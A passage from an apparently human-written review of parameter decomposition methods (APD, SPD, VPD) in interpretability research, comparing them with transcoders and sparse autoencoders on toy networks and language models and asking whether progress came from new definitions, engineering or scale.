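SPD split the identity matrix into two subcomponents in the small network and ten in the larger one, the fewest rank-one matrices that can sum to it. The individual subcomponents mean little because the split is not unique. A two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of one subcomponent that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, but subcomponents that copy along any other two perpendicular directions also sum to it. Only the two together are a mechanism, so interpreting them separately would mislead a researcher.

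On the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, SPD split the MLP's input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. When a single input was active, only the subcomponent for that input's function was important. SPD's neuron contributions matched the original network's more closely than APD's did, and no subcomponent partly computed a second function.

APD had divided the output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all important on every input, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had thought both results possible beforehand. They concluded that SPD's result was correct and that APD's was wrong because *k* had been badly chosen.

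They had some good reasons. The output weights apply one linear map to all 50 activations, with no non-linear step afterwards. The 100 functions produce overlapping patterns on those 50 neurons, so removing the weights that serve one function would also disturb others. SPD's version reproduced the original computation more cleanly. It also fitted a mathematical framework for computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time, and Bushnaq and colleagues say Linda Linsefors's corrections to the earlier theory helped them understand the network. But the developers hadn't known the correct answer for half of the MLP's weights and settled it partly by looking at what SPD produced, so that part of the experiment can't count as an independent test of SPD.

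SPD also worked on the two-layer network and a new three-layer one with 17 neurons per layer and 102 functions. APD had worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers. In both networks, SPD found subcomponents in each layer's input weights for each function, and the output weights of all the layers together behaved as one large component. But the results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the neuron contributions were also slightly too large, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand.

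APD and SPD both succeeded on networks with several layers. APD automatically joined the parts of a mechanism that lay in different layers, whereas SPD's developers grouped the subcomponents by hand.

### Splitting caused by negative masks

One of SPD's toy results looked like feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 50-neuron network with importance penalties of different strengths. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents of the input weights were important for the same function. At a medium strength, SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input weights, as expected, and 50 in the output weights. When the penalty was too strong, the output weights split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one for each function, and the network's output became less accurate.

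The cause was a mistake in how SPD calculated its masks. SPD gets each importance by limiting a predicted number to the range from 0 to 1. A hard limit gives training no gradient outside that range, so predictions there can get stuck. SPD therefore used "leaky" limits, which let values go slightly past one end. Goodfire's report on the training runs, *SPD paper report*, explains that the plotted importances could exceed 1 but not fall below 0, because training would otherwise not push them to be sparse.

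The masks used a lower limit that let importances fall below 0. An importance of −0.1 gives mask values from −0.1 to 1. A mask of −0.1 goes beyond removing the subcomponent and subtracts a tenth of it from the network. In the post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the splitting to this "math bug" and conclude that negative importances are a bad idea.

They also point out that the splitting came from a stronger penalty, whereas feature splitting in dictionaries comes from adding latents. The network with an identity matrix is a closer comparison, because SPD had spare subcomponents and left them unused. But the bug shows how much a toy result can depend on details of the training code. The developers noticed the excess pieces because they expected 50. In a language model, the same fault could easily have been mistaken for a finer set of mechanisms.

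### Was the network computing in superposition?

The 50-neuron network was the main evidence that parameter decomposition could separate computations in superposition. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) then argued, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, that the network doesn't compute in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, supervised their work.

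Their argument starts from the random directions in the residual stream. With 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so, and two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03. Each output therefore picks up a little of every other input. To reach the target, the MLP has to cancel this noise as well as compute the ReLUs, so its actual task for output *i* is

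ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where *M* is a fixed matrix, the "mixing matrix", that contains the small dot products between inputs with their signs reversed.

This makes the task easier. An MLP that computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per function. This is because an active input is positive half the time and the average square of a number between 0 and 1 is one third, so ignoring a function gives an average loss of 1/6. The trained network achieved about 0.06. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero and trained the MLP again, its loss no longer fell below 0.083.

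APD's developers had suggested that the noise might only help training find a good solution, which would then work without it. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by moving a network trained with the noise to the task without it and continuing to train. The loss jumped at once to 0.083 or more. When they increased the size of *M*, the loss fell almost in proportion, then rose again when the noise became large. Random matrices, especially symmetric ones, had much the same effect as the original *M*.

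The weights were consistent with this. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where *M* has positive eigenvalues, meaning that it scales vectors without reversing them. A likely reason is how *M* changes the linear part of the task. Since ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, the linear part is to multiply every input by a half. Adding *M* increases that multiplier along some directions and brings it closer to zero along others, so the MLP can devote its 50 neurons to the directions where the multiplier is largest.

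Bhagat and colleagues have not fully explained the network. An MLP they built directly from *M*, without training, beat 0.083 for some sizes of noise, but it performed worse than the trained network and its weights looked different. Their main conclusion still seems secure. The network's advantage disappears without the noise, so it can't come from an efficient way of computing 100 ReLUs.

This weakens the argument about the output weights. If the network isn't computing in superposition, the fact that SPD's answer agrees with a theory of computation in superposition is no reason to prefer it to APD's. SPD's subcomponents still match the weights, whatever the network is doing.

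### A trained network that does

Bushnaq suggested in response that squared error was the wrong loss and that one that penalised large errors more heavily might work. Suppose a network can either compute half of its functions perfectly and miss the rest by 1, or miss every function by 0.75. The mean squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so training would favour ignoring half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, the loss is still 0.5 in the first case but only 0.32 in the second.

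In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs, with two active on average. They removed the residual connection so that the network had no mixing matrix to use. Under squared error, the network learned only half of the functions. Under the fourth-power (L⁴) loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 up gave the same kind of solution.

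Most of how the network works is also understood. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. The weights from an input to its codeword's neurons are about 0.34, and the remaining input weights are slightly negative. Each function's output is read mostly from the same neurons. If two codewords of six neurons share one neuron, an input that activates the first also activates a sixth of the second. The network reduces the resulting false signals by scaling all its outputs down to about 81% of the correct value.

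Two tests support this account. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and moved them onto another input's codeword. The network's largest output was then always the one for the second input, so the set of neurons that fire identifies the input. They also replaced all the weights with a simplified version that used the same codewords and only three adjustable numbers, and its loss was 1.13 times the original's. Codewords they designed themselves worked just as well. Some of the variation in the trained weights remains unexplained.

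The codewords resemble Hänni and colleagues' construction, in which each feature connects to a random subset of the neurons. But their theory covers computing the AND of features that are on or off, whereas this network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs.

The paper cites an earlier network, from Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), as the first toy model of computation in superposition to arise through training. Gibson's network must identify which inputs are active and output the same value for each, however strong the input is. It learned something very like a Bloom filter, a method for storing a set compactly. A Bloom filter assigns each item a few positions in a row of bits and turns those bits on when the item is stored. If A has positions 1, 4 and 7 and B has positions 2, 4 and 9, storing A and B turns on bits 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. An item counts as stored if all its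 bits are on, so an item with positions 1, 2 and 9 would wrongly count as stored. Such errors are rare when few items are stored at once.

Gibson cautions that the explanation of the trained network is incomplete and that a toy network provides little direct evidence about larger models. Whether the network was the first of its kind also depends on the criteria used. A year earlier, *Compressed Computation*, which despite its title concerns a different task from APD's, had trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, but its circuits were dense. *Computation in Superposition*, a post about a network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names, found that training produced only part of the post's hand-designed mechanism.

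### Which claims the toy tests support

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues claim that parameter decomposition can identify known mechanisms in toy models that "operate on representations in superposition". Results on the networks with 5 and 40 features support this well, since the methods found more mechanisms than the activation space had dimensions. A stronger claim would be that the methods can separate functions a network computes in superposition. Results on the 50-neuron network seemed to show this, but they no longer do after Bhagat and colleagues' work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run APD and SPD on their L⁴ network, which would test the stronger claim directly.

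Even that test could be easier than it sounds. In APD's network, the 100 inputs lie along 100 independent directions, so the input weights can always be divided exactly into one rank-one piece per input, whatever the neurons compute. Finding this division still counts somewhat in SPD's favor, because the number of pieces is twice the rank of the matrix. But in a language model, a layer may have to read more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and then no such exact division would exist.

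Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a larger network of this kind, with 1,000 inputs, a 500-dimensional stream and 500 neurons. It also spread its errors evenly over all the functions, but they haven't checked whether the network uses codewords. Decomposing that network would come closer to the situation the theory describes.

The input weights of the L⁴ network should decompose into 100 subcomponents, each writing to the five to seven neurons of one codeword. The correct decomposition of the output weights is again uncertain. They form a single linear map that approximately reverses the input weights, which suggests one component of rank 50, as SPD found before. But the network also reads each function from its own small group of neurons, which could justify 100 separate components. Researchers would need to settle which decomposition is correct before running the methods for the result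 to count as a test.

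## Direct comparisons with transcoders, and a test by hand editing

Transcoders are the closest alternative to parameter decomposition, because they are also meant to describe what a layer computes. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their own 67-million-parameter model. VPD did much worse in an independent comparison in September 2026. Differences in score between two methods on such tests may come from the unit of analysis, but they may also come from the training objective or the effort put into the baseline.

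### What counts as one active element

Each method is meant to account for the model's output with few active elements, but "active" means something different in each. A transcoder latent is active when its own activation passes a threshold. A subcomponent is active when its causal importance is above zero, which should mean that the model needs it for this input. A subcomponent can respond strongly to the incoming activations and still count as inactive if other parts of the network later suppress its effect. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* draws the same contrast for APD, where attributions filter out interference between overlapping elements, as the threshold does in a transcoder.

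The elements also differ in size. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A per-layer latent reads 768 numbers and writes 768, so it has 1,536 weights. A cross-layer latent at the first of the four layers reads 768 numbers and writes 768 to each layer, so it has 3,840 weights. An MLP subcomponent connects the stream to the neurons, or the neurons to the stream, so it also has 3,840.

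Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active elements in three ways. Suppose every method had 16 active elements per encoder or weight matrix. The counts would be roughly:

| Way of counting | Subcomponents | Per-layer latents | Cross-layer latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per encoder or weight matrix | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Per MLP output (last layer) | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| Weights in all active elements | 491,520 | 98,304 | 172,032 |

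The second count doubles for VPD because each MLP has two weight matrices. It is highest for cross-layer latents because latents from all four layers contribute to the last output. By the third count, VPD uses five times as many weights as the per-layer transcoders, so comparing raw L0 would make VPD look better than it should.

### Sparsity against accuracy

For the main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's next-token loss rose. VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder at a given sparsity, however they measured sparsity.

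However, the transcoders had trained on their usual objective, which is to reproduce each MLP's output one layer at a time. VPD trains on the model's final output, which is much closer to what the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders, and they trained new ones to minimise the KL divergence at the final output, as VPD does.

This raised a further choice. When transcoders replace several MLPs, a later one can receive either the original model's residual stream or a stream that contains the earlier transcoders' errors. Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate versions for the two cases, and a third version that replaced only one MLP at a time. They then tested every version under all three conditions. The increases in loss were:

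| Method | Test that matches its training | Test that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Per-layer, trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer, trained one MLP at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

An increase of 0.3 cuts the probability of the correct next token by about a quarter on a typical token, and an increase of 3 cuts it by 95%.

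VPD no longer outperforms transcoders when the training objectives are matched. In the test on the original stream, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents added a loss of 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. VPD's lead in the main comparison therefore came largely from the training objective and isn't evidence for VPD's choice of unit.

VPD is much more stable, though. A transcoder trained behind other transcoders learns to correct their errors as well as to imitate its own MLP, so if those errors disappear, its corrections introduce new ones. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem. A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well in all three tests, so these large gaps are evidence that the transcoders don't compute what the MLPs compute.

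Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for VPD's stability. First, VPD masks a random selection of weight matrices at each training step, so its subcomponents must work with both intact and altered inputs. Second, the masked model keeps the original architecture and uses pieces of the original weights. Only the second reason concerns the choice to decompose parameters rather than activations. Training a transcoder on a random mixture of replaced and intact layers would help separate the two effects, but each transcoder in this comparison was trained under a single condition.

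VPD also had more resources. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder. A transcoder selects its active latents with one linear map and a threshold, while VPD uses its much larger importance predictor, which none of the three counts includes.

### Whether the elements are interpretable

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with intruder detection. They showed a language model several texts that activate one element and one "intruder" that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. This is easier when the other texts have something in common. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

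VPD's scores rose sharply when Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance was above 0.1. With this filter, subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders with the usual layer-by-layer objective, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. They justify the filter by noting that leaving out the subcomponents below 0.1 barely affects the model's loss. This is reasonable, but a similar filter on weak latent activations might have raised the transcoders' scores too.

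Together with the loss results, this supports VPD more strongly than either test alone. Training transcoders on the final output made them more accurate but harder to interpret. VPD also trains on the final output, yet it matches the more interpretable transcoders. But intruder detection only measures whether the texts that activate an element are alike, not whether the element does what those texts suggest.

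### Giving each method spare capacity

Bushnaq and colleagues next tested for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks broad latents into narrow ones. They ran VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition, and counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. Every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive, and sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition comes from a different criterion, based on average importance.) In transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly all were alive at both sizes.

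Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the ablation requirement, which doesn't apply to transcoders. Narrow copies of one mechanism would fail the requirement because the output would be too large whenever the masks left several copies in place. The researchers report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a small model trained on simple stories.

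They also checked for splitting by comparing the directions that elements write to. Two elements matched if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, as would happen if those latents had split. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

This second result is weaker than it looks, because many subcomponents may have had no match at all, and a subcomponent with no match can't show splitting. Even between two VPD runs that differ only in random seed, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest counterpart is 0.48, just below the threshold for a match. The count of live subcomponents doesn't have this problem and is the best evidence in the comparison that VPD fixes a known fault of dictionaries. The improvement seems to come mostly from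 the ablation requirement, which is part of the training objective and could in principle apply to transcoders as well.

### Agreement between runs

Another known fault of activation dictionaries is that training with different seeds gives different results, and VPD is no more consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, matched each element in one run to the most similar element in another, and averaged the similarities.

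| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, layer-by-layer objective | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, layer-by-layer objective | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, final-output objective | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, final-output objective | 0.35 |
| VPD before training, either direction | 0.13 |

For whole subcomponents, the similarity was only 0.28. This is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is 0.25. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32.

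The training objective affects repeatability more than the unit does here. Changing the objective lowered the score of per-layer transcoders from 0.81 to 0.44, and VPD scores close to the transcoders that share its objective. But transcoders as people normally use them give much more repeatable results than VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. If so, it is harder to call the subcomponents from any one run the network's mechanisms.

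### An independent comparison on larger models

The main outside test comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) at the University of Florida. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B. They compared VPD with a transcoder and with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

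A transcoder can be compared with VPD by treating each latent as a rank-one matrix that reads the latent's input direction and writes its output direction. The latent's threshold determines when the matrix is active. ASPD is similar, but it uses a sparse autoencoder, trained at the same time on the residual stream, to determine which pieces are active. Transcoders and ASPD both learn to reproduce the output of the original weight matrix, not the model's final output. Neither requires its pieces to sum to the original weights, a defining property of parameter decomposition in Bushnaq and colleagues' work.

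The judge in their intruder test saw four real examples and one intruder, so guessing would score 0.20. The scores were:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On GPT-2 small, VPD with the 0.1 filter matched the transcoder, which agrees with what Bushnaq and colleagues found on their small model. On the two larger models, it scored close to chance. VPD's pieces in Gemma were also highly redundant. On average, two pieces shared 44% of the kinds of token they were active on, compared with 3% for ASPD.

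In a second test, Cao and colleagues checked whether a piece writes what its activating texts suggest. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the latent that each piece affected most. A language model then rated how similar the piece and the latent were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. On Qwen3 8B, the ratings exceeded those for random pairs by 0.61 with ASPD, 0.64 with the transcoder and 0.17 with VPD.

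These results are a serious warning about using VPD on larger models, but too little tuning may explain part of them. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually needs a new importance penalty and new learning rates. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient and learning rates for all three models, and trained on 2 billion tokens. They found that VPD often had far too many or too few active pieces. When they added an automatic adjustment to correct this, the score on Qwen3 8B was still only 0.20, so the wrong level of sparsity can't be the whole explanation.

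Cao and colleagues put more weight on the training signal. VPD learns about a matrix from changes in the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal passes through many later layers. They therefore trained a version of VPD that also had to reproduce the matrix's own output. With the 0.1 filter, its scores rose to 0.38 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.34 on Qwen3 8B, which are better than chance but still well below ASPD's scores.

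Cao and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding VPD's requirements to the transcoder. Requiring the pieces to sum to the weights lowered its score on Qwen3 8B from 0.60 to 0.36, and requiring robustness to random ablations lowered it to 0.22. The requirements that make VPD's pieces faithful may therefore make them harder to interpret, at least with this training recipe. They still think the ablation requirement is valuable, partly because it should prevent splitting, but say that adapting it to their methods would take more work. Their tests cover interpretability and editing, so a piece could score well on them without being part of how the original network computes.

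In both papers, the method the researchers knew best performed better, so neither result gives much evidence of how the other method would perform with equally careful tuning.

### Changing how the model completes emoticons

If subcomponents are real parts of a model, changing one should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't simply link the colon to "o", because colons have many other uses.

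Six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third MLP were active on the first characters of emoticons and rarely anywhere else. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of them without any training. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the model's score for "o". The subcomponent's dot product with its input is negative on emoticons, so they reversed the sign of the new direction to compensate.

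Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method that keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. The adapters changed the same MLP output matrix as the hand edit. They were trained to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing the predictions on the 20 tokens before and after. The researchers measured side effects with the KL divergence between the original and edited models, both on those nearby tokens and across the whole dataset.

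| Adapter's training examples | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter better | Hand edit better |
| 947 | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The 947 examples contain fewer than 40,000 tokens, so the adapters needed little data to beat the hand edit. But they had some help from the decomposition, because their examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important. Someone without the decomposition would have had to find the emoticons another way. The measure of success also covered only those places, so it doesn't show whether the edit worked on emoticons that the other five subcomponents handle.

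Bushnaq and colleagues chose this example because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they call it "cherry picked". They also used the first editing technique they tried, and think that accounting for the layer between the edit and the output could reduce the side effects. They think hand editing is most promising where labelled examples are scarce or where people need to understand the edit. The experiment supports the claim that a person can change a behaviour by editing one subcomponent. It doesn't test whether subcomponents are better than latents for this purpose, because the only baseline was fine-tuning.

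Cao and colleagues did compare the units, using deletion instead of rewriting. They chose a latent from the separate autoencoder and subtracted from the weight matrix the pieces that seemed to affect it most. They then measured the share of the resulting change in the autoencoder's latents that fell on the chosen one, and divided it by the share when they deleted the same number of random pieces. On Qwen3 8B, the ratio was 6.7 for ASPD, 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. VPD also scored 0.9 on GPT-2 small, so by this measure choosing its pieces deliberately was no better than choosing them at random.

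This test may favour ASPD and the transcoder, because the autoencoder that defines the targets is an activation dictionary with the same sparsity rule and much the same training recipe as theirs. If a model's real mechanisms don't correspond to such a dictionary's latents, as supporters of parameter decomposition argue, a good set of subcomponents could fail the test. But the intruder test doesn't use the autoencoder, and VPD's scores on the larger models were close to chance there too.

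## What drove the progress: new definitions, engineering or scale

Parameter decomposition moved from toy networks to a small language model in about fifteen months. One explanation is that interpretability researchers had been using the wrong unit, and a better definition let them advance. Another is that a capable team put a lot of time and compute into a hard training problem, and might have made similar progress with dictionaries. The method's developers recorded which problems they ran into and who solved them, which gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

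### What each explanation predicts

If the definition of the unit was the bottleneck, a new definition tested on a small model should fix faults that dictionaries with millions of latents still have. The improvement should remain when both methods train on the same objective, because otherwise the objective could be the cause. If scale or labour was the bottleneck, results should improve with more compute, tuning and people without a new definition, and dictionaries should improve in the same way.

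Engineering could also have been the main constraint. A definition of a mechanism may be right from the start but useless until someone works out how to train a decomposition that satisfies it. If so, better optimisation should remove the obstacles without changing the definition.

### From APD to SPD

APD already used the new unit. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* mostly justifies leaving dictionaries by citing their measured faults, such as reconstruction error, unexplained feature geometry and the lack of canonical units. But the new unit alone didn't produce a practical method. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the SPD paper that APD found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings.

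The SPD paper lists three obstacles with the earlier method. The first was memory, since every component was as large as the whole network. This is wasteful if most mechanisms have low rank and occupy only a few layers, so SPD uses rank-one pieces of single matrices instead. That was mainly an engineering decision, but it means SPD does not directly identify mechanisms that span several matrices. The paper left a general way of grouping the pieces to future work.

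The other two obstacles were the need to guess how many components an input uses and the unreliable gradient-based attributions. SPD removed both by defining a subcomponent's importance as the degree to which it can't be ablated without changing the output, and by learning to predict that importance.

This is the clearest case of a new definition removing an obstacle, although it built on older ideas. Researchers had long ablated parts of networks to see what they did, and some had trained masks to find the parts that a task needs. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the VPD paper that those methods learned one mask for a whole set of inputs and used the mask itself as the ablation. SPD predicts importance separately for each input and uses the prediction only to limit how much a random mask may remove.

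Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary for a wider audience, acknowledges that SPD remained sensitive to its settings and that its developers had tested it only on models where they knew what to look for.

### From SPD to VPD

Most of the next problems appeared when the team tried to decompose language models. Bushnaq and colleagues write that these attempts revealed several faults they had missed on toy networks, and that they had "under-appreciated" how much damage the worst combinations of ablations could do.

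VPD's search for those combinations is an engineering improvement rather than a new definition. SPD already required the output to stay the same under every permitted mask, and used random masks because nobody can test them all. VPD enforces the same formal condition more effectively, although the paper presents the search as a stronger notion of what it means for a piece to be removable.

Several people helped make the search computationally practical. The paper's contributions statement credits Lucius Bushnaq with the idea, with some input from Linda Linsefors. Oliver Clive-Griffin proposed keeping the damaging masks from one batch to the next, and Dan Braun proposed updating them several times per training step. The team also tested the search against a control decomposition with the same settings but no adversarial term. The version with the search did much better when masks removed most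 of each unimportant subcomponent.

For subcomponents with two roles, by contrast, an observation led to a new definition, and experiments settled its form. Lee Sharkey noticed that some subcomponents had unrelated roles for positive and negative inputs. This showed that a rank-one piece can still be too complicated, so the team needed a stricter definition of simplicity. Bushnaq then worked out the frequency penalty through discussions with Linsefors and others and much trial and error. A theorist could have found the same gap on paper, since the ping pong construction shows it without a trained network, but the contributions statement lists Sharkey's observation as part of the motivation.

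SPD's developers had deliberately let importances fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 to make training more stable. This produced the negative masks behind SPD's spurious splitting, and the developers later found that negative masks made training less stable. Bushnaq devised a corrected lower limit after talking to Sharkey, then noticed a problem with the first version. Linsefors suggested letting the training signal through below zero only when it would raise the predicted importance, which stops predictions from drifting ever lower.

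| Obstacle | What removed it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Every component as large as the network | Rank-one pieces | Engineering |
| Guessing the number of active components | Importance defined by ablation | Definition |
| Unreliable gradient attributions | Importance defined by ablation | Definition |
| Damaging masks that random sampling missed | Adversarial search | Engineering, after an observation |
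| Subcomponents with two roles | Frequency penalty | Definition, after an observation |
| Splitting caused by negative masks | Corrected lower limit | Engineering |
| A separate model run for each matrix | Masking a random selection of matrices | Engineering |
| Predictors that saw only one subcomponent's input | One large transformer | Engineering and scale |

By these labels, two changes of definition removed three obstacles, and engineering removed the other five. The labels involve some judgement, and someone who thinks of a definition as whatever the training loss rewards would count the adversarial search as a change of definition rather than as engineering. The definitions determined what the method should find, but most of the work went into making the training succeed. According to the contributions statement, the method changed many times in response to experiments. Clive-Griffin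 designed at least three other architectures for the importance predictor before the final one, and Braun and Bushnaq tuned settings throughout the project.

### Whether the gains fit the predictions

Feature splitting provides the best evidence that definitions mattered. VPD ended with about the same number of live subcomponents when it started with eight times as many, although this was on a model with only 67 million parameters. Dictionaries still split their latents at far larger sizes. However, the improvement seems to come from the ablation requirement, which isn't tied to parameters. This suggests that the progress came more from a new definition of when a part counts as used than from a new unit.

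Attention layers offer a stronger case for using parameter subcomponents as the unit of analysis. Researchers have found it hard to use one kind of dictionary for both attention layers and MLPs, whereas VPD treats all weight matrices alike. A subcomponent of a query or value matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so the method can find a computation that several heads share. Bushnaq and colleagues report that most subcomponents in attention layers do span several heads. They contrast this with work by Kamath and others, which extended attribution graphs to attention but did not find units shared between heads. However, Bushnaq and colleagues' numerical comparisons with transcoders covered only the MLPs, so this advantage hasn't been tested in a matched comparison.

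The other results fit less well with the view that new definitions drove the progress. VPD's lead in accuracy over transcoders disappeared when both were trained with the same objective, and its results varied between seeds about as much as those transcoders' results did.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compare VPD with an autoencoder used on GPT-4. With only the important subcomponents kept in every layer, their model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training. Gao and colleagues' autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, scored 10% on a similar measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. This seems to favour VPD, but GPT-4 is a vastly larger model with much more to capture. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

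The small-scale success also took a lot of computation. The language model trained on about 52 billion tokens and the decomposition on about 13 billion, but VPD's importance predictor has eight times as many weights as the language model. Training the predictor alone therefore took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model. More work also seems to be needed, because the decomposition doesn't hold up well against a long search. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better search methods and better importance predictors to help, both of which would be engineering improvements.

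The history of one method can't fully separate these causes, because the developers gained ideas, people and resources at the same time. SPD had three authors and came out about five months after APD. By then, the core developers had moved from Apollo Research to a company with more money for compute. VPD had eight authors and came out on 5 May 2026, ten months after SPD, going by the dates on Goodfire's research page. No comparable team spent the same period improving dictionaries for the same small model, so there is no baseline for comparison.

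The developers also did most of the evaluations themselves. The main outside test, by Cao and colleagues, found VPD close to chance on two larger models. A contributions statement also mostly lists the changes the team kept. If the team tried other new definitions or engineering changes that failed, leaving them out would make that type of change look more productive than it was.

### How dictionaries grew

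The history of activation dictionaries seems to fit the scale view better. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained up to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained 16 million on GPT-4, and in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionaries grew more than 200-fold in about two years and moved from a small model to commercial ones. The unit was still a direction in activation space, and reconstruction improved with size.

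Dictionaries also changed in ways other than scale. Some replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, an engineering improvement. Transcoders gave dictionaries a new target, and cross-layer transcoders let one latent represent something that several layers compute. These two changes are closer to new definitions because they concern what a latent is supposed to be. Without them, adding latents would have given a finer description of activations but no direct way to draw attribution graphs.

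Making autoencoders bigger didn't fix all their faults. Goodfire's SPD summary describes larger ones as showing a model's behaviour at different resolutions, without getting closer to the simplest explanation of how it works. Leask and colleagues' work on dictionaries of different sizes supports this, although they didn't study the very largest ones.

Working at scale has also raised new questions of definition. In a transcoder, the fixed strength of the connection between two latents is called a virtual weight. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of which go unused across millions of tokens because the two latents they connect are never active together. Anthropic's researchers had suggested that these are interference, a by-product of crowding many features into one space. The post defines a connection as interference if it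 is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, rather than looking for a set of "real" weights hidden behind the model's actual ones. A larger dictionary would contain more virtual weights but wouldn't help researchers choose between these definitions.

Dictionaries still have a large practical lead over parameter decomposition. They already work on commercial models, and the infrastructure for studying activations keeps growing. In February 2026 Goodfire described collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the model VPD decomposed. The company has not abandoned dictionaries, since 16 days after VPD it published *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which defends using autoencoders for curved structure.

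OpenAI has tried making models easier to interpret instead of improving the methods for analyzing them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, describes small transformers trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers could then reduce a model to a small circuit for a simple task and understand what its individual neurons did. Bricken and colleagues had earlier trained networks without superposition and failed to get neurons that each represented one concept, so restricting the weights seems to work better. Sparser weights make a model less capable for its size, but larger models improve the tradeoff between capability and interpretability.

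This result supports both explanations, because the progress began with a new idea about what to constrain and scale then made the idea more useful. But the method mainly explains models trained this way, whereas dictionaries and parameter decomposition are meant for existing models. Goodfire's SPD summary raises the related possibility of training models with parameter components built in from the start.

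### What researchers think is missing

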